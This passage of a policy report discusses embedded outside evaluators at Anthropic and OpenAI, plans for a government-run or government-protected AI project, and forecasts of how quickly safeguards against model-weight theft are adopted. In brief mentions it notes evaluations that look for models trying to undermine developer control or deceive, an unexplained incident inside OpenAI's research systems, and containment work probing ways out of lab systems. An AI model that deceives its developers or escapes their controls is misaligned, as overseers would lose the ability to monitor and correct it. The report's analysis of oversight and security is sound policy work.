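In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same promise. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive people, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do embedded evaluations itself. But its argument is sound, since the incident happened inside OpenAI's research systems before any release.

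Anthropic began first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, would have employee-like access and publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could require some redactions.

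The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and did not test whether someone could steal the weights. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and explain which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

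In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority whenever it liked. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab employees. The November assessment partly answers the first objection, because METR published conclusions that caused public concern about Anthropic, but Anthropic can still withdraw METR's authority. A federal agency can obstruct its inspector general, and presidents have fired many inspectors general, but the agency cannot cancel the yearly evaluation that Congress requires.

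OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessments cover alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behavior such as deception.

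In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's promise. He thought it might still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

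These programs could improve what the public knows about containment. An assessor who finds that OpenAI's monitors miss certain tasks would be doing work similar to GAO's on logging. But neither OpenAI's announced scope nor METR's first assessment of Anthropic covers the questions that federal auditors ask every year, such as how quickly staff patch known flaws, who holds administrator accounts and whether the device inventory is complete. An evaluator with access like METR's could ask them. For now, the public has to rely almost entirely on the labs' own statements about how well they protect their weights.

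## What the record predicts for state-run and lab-run AI projects

An agency running a frontier AI project would probably have only a 10 to 20 percent chance of adding a complicated new safeguard within six months, and perhaps a 50 percent chance of adding a simple one. But government can vet staff and hunt for spies in ways that no lab can. The federal record is therefore a stronger argument against letting an agency run the project than against letting government help protect it.

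### Four ways to run a project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes three routes to a national AI project: government could nationalize AI companies, start its own project, or form a partnership with them. For security, it matters more who employs the staff and who protects the systems. On that basis there are four main forms:

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who handles security | Closest example |
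|---|---|---|---|
| Agency on government networks | Government | The agency | The CIA unit that built hacking tools |
| National laboratory | A contractor | The contractor, under Energy Department rules | Nuclear weapons laboratories |
| Private lab under government rules | The lab | The lab, with government setting and checking the rules | Companies that build military aircraft |
| Private lab alone | The lab | The lab | Most frontier AI work today |

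An agency would struggle to build a frontier model from scratch. Nguyen, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, wrote that the United States relies on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer. An agency would therefore need a lab's models and staff, by contract or by force. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of AI brought the possibility of a takeover into public debate, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

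### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a national AI project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It requires the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud services and federal scientific data in one platform, and to use that platform to train scientific models and AI agents. The department had until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one research problem.

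Genesis mostly fits the national laboratory form, but it admits far more outsiders than a weapons laboratory would. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reported that the first funding round gave 342 organizations, including universities and companies, access to its shared cloud. The platform includes open and classified systems, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*.

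It is also much smaller than a frontier project. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reported that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, according to Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025).

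Trump's order calls for "the highest standards of vetting" for users and for compliance with federal cybersecurity standards, but it specifies no technical safeguards. Lee (2026) argued in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* that the department was connecting its supercomputers faster than it was securing them. The laboratories previously isolated these machines, admitted a small group of vetted researchers and put speed ahead of security. Under Genesis, a single job may run across a laboratory's supercomputer, a commercial cloud and a shared data store. A stolen login could then open several systems, and a tampered software package could run on a sensitive one. Lee also thinks the laboratories lack the records and analysts to notice odd behavior among so many users.

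Lee works for ShorePoint, a contractor, and gives no measurements or examples of break-ins. But each weakness he describes played a part in the OPM, SolarWinds or CIA case, so his concerns deserve an audit.

### What NSPM-11 orders

In June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that the memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries.

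The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. Agencies may then share threat intelligence, stage practice attacks, help vet staff and strengthen data centers. Labs can decline this help, and agencies don't have to offer every kind.

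NSPM-11 therefore offers labs government help without imposing government security rules on them. Its instructions to agencies are firmer, though it provides no money of its own. Agencies had 90 days to plan high-security computing facilities for advanced AI and 120 days to write basic AI security practices for national security work. Both deadlines had passed by mid-October, but there is little public evidence of what agencies finished.

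Some labs already depend partly on government security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* reports that in May 2026 eight AI companies agreed to deploy their technology on the Defense Department's classified networks. If a company installs a copy of its weights there, a thief could try to steal them from either the government's network or the company's.

### The case for government security

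The best-known case for government protection of AI labs is "Lock Down the Labs," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He argues that only government can vet staff intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks, and guard data centers like military bases. The NSA also knows far more than any company about how foreign states attack.

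A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if that were its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10 percent would more or less take a government project. This estimate comes from one unnamed person, has no published method, and is more than two years old.

Aschenbrenner concedes that government has an imperfect security record, and he includes the OPM theft in his list of what state hackers have achieved. His argument therefore depends on a project getting the protection that government gives its best-kept secrets, which OPM's files never had. In the *IV. The Project* section of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government project would begin by 2027 or 2028, probably through defense contracts or a joint venture. He expected government to be "incredibly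 late and hamfisted", but thought a private company probably couldn't withstand China's full effort.

Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists, don't think defenses alone can protect a project, so they want an offensive counterintelligence team to look for spies and disrupt rival projects. They also assert that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. That may be true, but they rely on interviews, many of them anonymous, and publish no evidence that an outsider could check.

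Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists Harris and Harris spoke to, including some who worked in government, doubted that government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris propose that a department, probably Energy, supervise the project and monitor its security while labs supply the technical expertise. Even under this very hawkish proposal, the project would be closer to a private lab under government rules than to an agency-run project.

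A 2026 report on automated AI research by the think tank IFP also combines the two. IFP thinks AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights. It wants the government to build a small data center that meets level 4 or 5 on RAND's security scale, so that a lab could move its most sensitive models there in an emergency. RAND estimates that a trial version would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. This seems a good use of government's strengths if the facility is ready before the emergency.

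### The case for the labs

Labs have the people who know how to build frontier models, newer systems than most agencies, and fewer approvals to wait for. Harris and Harris concede much of this, writing that government isn't equipped to move talent and money as fast as frontier AI requires. OpenAI's containment changes in 2026 took weeks or months, while many federal orders have taken years.

Strict government vetting could also make a project lose some of its best people. A senior researcher at one leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad. Intelligence professionals told them that the ordinary top-secret clearance process is too slow and misses useful information. They propose faster private background checks and wider use of a program that lets national laboratories employ foreigners.

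However, a lab that can fix a flaw quickly may still choose not to. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights. The researcher said the flaws stayed open for months even though staff had reported them. Nobody has confirmed this account publicly.

Competition gives labs a reason to delay security measures. *Situational Awareness* uses the example of measures that slow research by 10 percent. A lab that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals, though the country would gain if every lab adopted them. Government rules could solve that problem without the government running the labs.

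*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* offers a different reply to Aschenbrenner, arguing that government can protect its secret uses of AI without locking up the underlying models, because it already knows how to guard the secret information that makes those uses valuable. Guarding that information works against a spy who wants to know what the CIA does with a model, but not against one who wants the model itself, for example to speed up AI research at home.

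Much of the public argument over who should control AI has little to do with network security. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes demands for central control as a response to every major new technology. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants a government takeover because he doesn't trust wealthy owners with what he considers a dangerous weapon. Either could be right about power but wrong about whether the government or the labs would better protect the model weights.

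### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI, AI that can match people at essentially all mental work. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. It would probably also get the best security government can provide.

But a single project would be a more tempting target, so spies might attack it harder and earlier. If it grew larger than the separate labs combined, it would also have more employees to recruit and more buildings to enter. And government could protect several labs without merging them, or require them to protect themselves. Forethought concludes that the effect of a merger on theft is unclear. It expects a merger to protect weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which would have the skill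 to steal them and a stronger motive. Overall it leans against merging, mainly because one project would concentrate too much power.

Merging several labs into a single project could still reduce the risk of theft, because when labs have similar models, a thief needs to rob only one. Suppose three labs each have a 20 percent chance of losing their weights over three years, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A single project could attract much stronger attacks and face a 40 percent risk, double that of each lab, and still be safer. It would lose that advantage if its risk rose above about 49 percent. These numbers are invented, and in practice the labs' models would differ in value.

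*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for such a project in case the US government takes direct control anyway. The proposals are useful whichever side is right about merging, since a crisis might leave little time to design these features.

### Which causes of delay would carry over?

An AI project would not face every problem that slowed civilian agencies. The table gives a rough judgment for the three forms of project in which government has a large role.

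| Cause of delay | Agency | National laboratory | Private lab under government rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hiring | Yes | Mainly clearances | Mainly clearances |
| Procurement and late budgets | Yes | Partly | Only where government pays or approves |
| Divided authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old systems | Not if it builds a new data center | Yes, if it uses existing supercomputers | Less |
| Security as a low priority | Possible | Possible | Possible |
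| Small budgets | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |

NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers for AI specialists, which could narrow the pay gap. It would not shorten the wait for a security clearance, which has also slowed CISA's hiring.

Budget delays might be easier to avoid. Harris and Harris recommend money that doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year, so that a stopgap spending law couldn't freeze the project. They acknowledge that Congress rarely agrees to this because doing so means giving up some control.

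Authority already looks divided. NSPM-11 makes four officials jointly responsible for the partnerships with labs. Under the Genesis order, the energy secretary carries out the program while the president's science adviser leads it and coordinates the other agencies. If a laboratory, a cloud company and two departments must all approve a new safeguard, it can't take effect until the last of them agrees.

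Old systems should matter less for a new project. Harris and Harris know of several teams studying whether an existing data center can meet the highest security standards, and the teams' preliminary answer is no. If that holds, a project would need a new data center, which would take time to build but would avoid old software. Genesis doesn't have that advantage because it relies on machines the laboratories already own.

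Low priority is the hardest cause to judge. A project with the president's backing would get plenty of attention, but mostly for its results. In a race with China, an agency or a company running the project could easily put security second, as the CIA's hacking unit did.

### Theft, sabotage and AI defenses

Government's largest advantage over private labs is in preventing the theft of model weights. It can vet staff, run counterintelligence and use classified warnings about what foreign spies are planning. A state-run project also wouldn't have to sell access over the internet, so it could keep every copy of its best models on an isolated network, as RAND's highest security level requires. The advantage disappears if the project neglects basic controls, since an isolated network does little to stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive.

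The comparison is more mixed for sabotage of training. Harris and Harris describe an attack costing about $20,000 that could shut down a multibillion-dollar facility for six months, and say a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Government is better at guarding buildings, but a single national project would put most of the work in one place, whereas an attack on one of several labs would leave the others running. Sabotage can also lead to theft, because a project that loses its secure data center may have to stop or move to a less secure one.

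A saboteur could instead tamper quietly with a project's software or training data. Both federal agencies and the security firm FireEye installed the compromised SolarWinds update without noticing the tampering, so neither government nor industry has a clear advantage in detecting it. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system the military depends on without federal knowledge and approval. This requirement makes tampering by a supplier harder, but it could also delay an urgent fix.

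Labs are likely to adopt AI defenses sooner than state-run projects. They have new models before anyone else, and OpenAI already uses its strongest ones to look for ways out of its systems. NSPM-11 tells agencies to change their purchasing because national security staff have had less capable models than the public. A state-run project that built frontier models would close that gap for its staff. But it would still have to approve an AI agent before letting it alter a classified network, and attackers could be using similar agents in the meantime.

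### A forecast for a three-year project

Suppose an agency starts a three-year AI project and learns on the first day that it needs a new safeguard within six months. The slow precedents are OMB's orders on networked devices and zero trust. After 33 months, 7 of 22 large agencies had met the requirements for networked devices, and after 55 months, 5 of 22 had addressed all the zero trust guidance that GAO checked.

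These results give a six-month chance of compliance if we assume that unfinished agencies comply at a steady rate. If a share *s* is still unfinished after *T* months, the share unfinished after six months is *s* raised to the power 6/*T*. For the inventories, that is (15/22)^(6/33), or 0.93, so the chance of finishing within six months is 7 percent.

The 2015 cyber sprint is the precedent for fast adoption. Civilian agencies' use of strong authentication rose from 42 to 81 percent in seven months, closing about two-thirds of the gap to full use. But only nine agencies, up from none, came close to requiring the card for all their administrators. If those nine were among the 23 largest civilian agencies, they made up about 40 percent of that group.

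| Precedent | Result | Chance within six months | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero trust guidance | 5 of 22 agencies after 55 months | 3% | 16% |
| Device inventories | 7 of 22 agencies after 33 months | 7% | 34% |
| 2015 sprint, agencies nearly finished | About 9 of 23 by November 2015 | About 40% | Not estimated |
| 2015 sprint, share of the gap closed | 39 of 58 missing points in about seven months | About 65% | Not estimated |

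The forecast depends almost entirely on whether the slow cases or the sprint is the right precedent. If the forecast is 5 percent under the slow cases and 40 to 65 percent under the sprint, a 20 percent chance that the sprint is the right precedent gives a combined forecast of 12 to 17 percent. A 50 percent chance gives 23 to 35 percent, and an 80 percent chance gives 33 to 53 percent.

Which precedent applies depends mostly on the safeguard. If the project wants two people to approve any copying of the weights, and its staff already have security keys and software that supports this, the chance of success is perhaps even. That case resembles the sprint, when most staff already had cards. Limits on how fast data can leave the network are more like the inventories, because engineers must find every exit, buy hardware for each one and test that normal work can continue. A 10 to 20 percent chance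 seems reasonable for those limits. This is higher than the slow cases would suggest, because a new project should have more money and fewer forgotten machines.

These estimates are rough. Assuming a steady rate may overstate progress in the first six months, when agencies are still looking for money. The estimates could also be too low, because GAO gave agencies a failing mark for missing a single requirement, and some of the zero trust requirements dated only from July 2024. Counting from then raises the six-month figure from 3 to 6 percent, which is still low.

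No comparable set of cases exists for labs. A lab would probably have a better than even chance of adding a software safeguard it wanted, but this is a guess based mostly on OpenAI's account of how quickly it chose to cut off live internet access in 2026. For the strongest protections, a lab would probably be late too. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that RAND's level 5 could take five years of research, longer than the whole project.

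Delays matter a great deal in a short project. If the safeguard arrived after 33 months, it would protect only the last three months of a three-year project. The project could instead stop training until the safeguard was ready, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. This would delay the project but protect its weights. Whoever runs the project should therefore decide before it starts who has the authority to stop it.

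### What would change the forecast

Several results could move these estimates a long way:

- **Patching:** If most agencies meet CISA's new three-day deadlines within the first few months, the sprint will look like a better precedent, at least for countable tasks.
- **Genesis:** An independent audit could show how quickly the laboratories added safeguards after they opened their systems to hundreds of organizations. Good results would count for more than the civilian record because the work is so similar.
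- **A secure government data center:** If government builds the facility IFP recommends, the time from order to first use would be direct evidence of how fast it can protect weights.
- **Practice attacks on labs:** NSPM-11 allows agencies to help test labs' defenses. If the NSA repeatedly failed to steal a lab's weights, the case for moving them to government would be much weaker. If it succeeded easily and the lab took a year to fix the problem, the labs' reputation for speed would mean little.
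- **A confirmed theft:** The loss of a leading model to a foreign state would strengthen the case for government protection if it happened at a lab, and weaken it if the thief took the copy on a government network.
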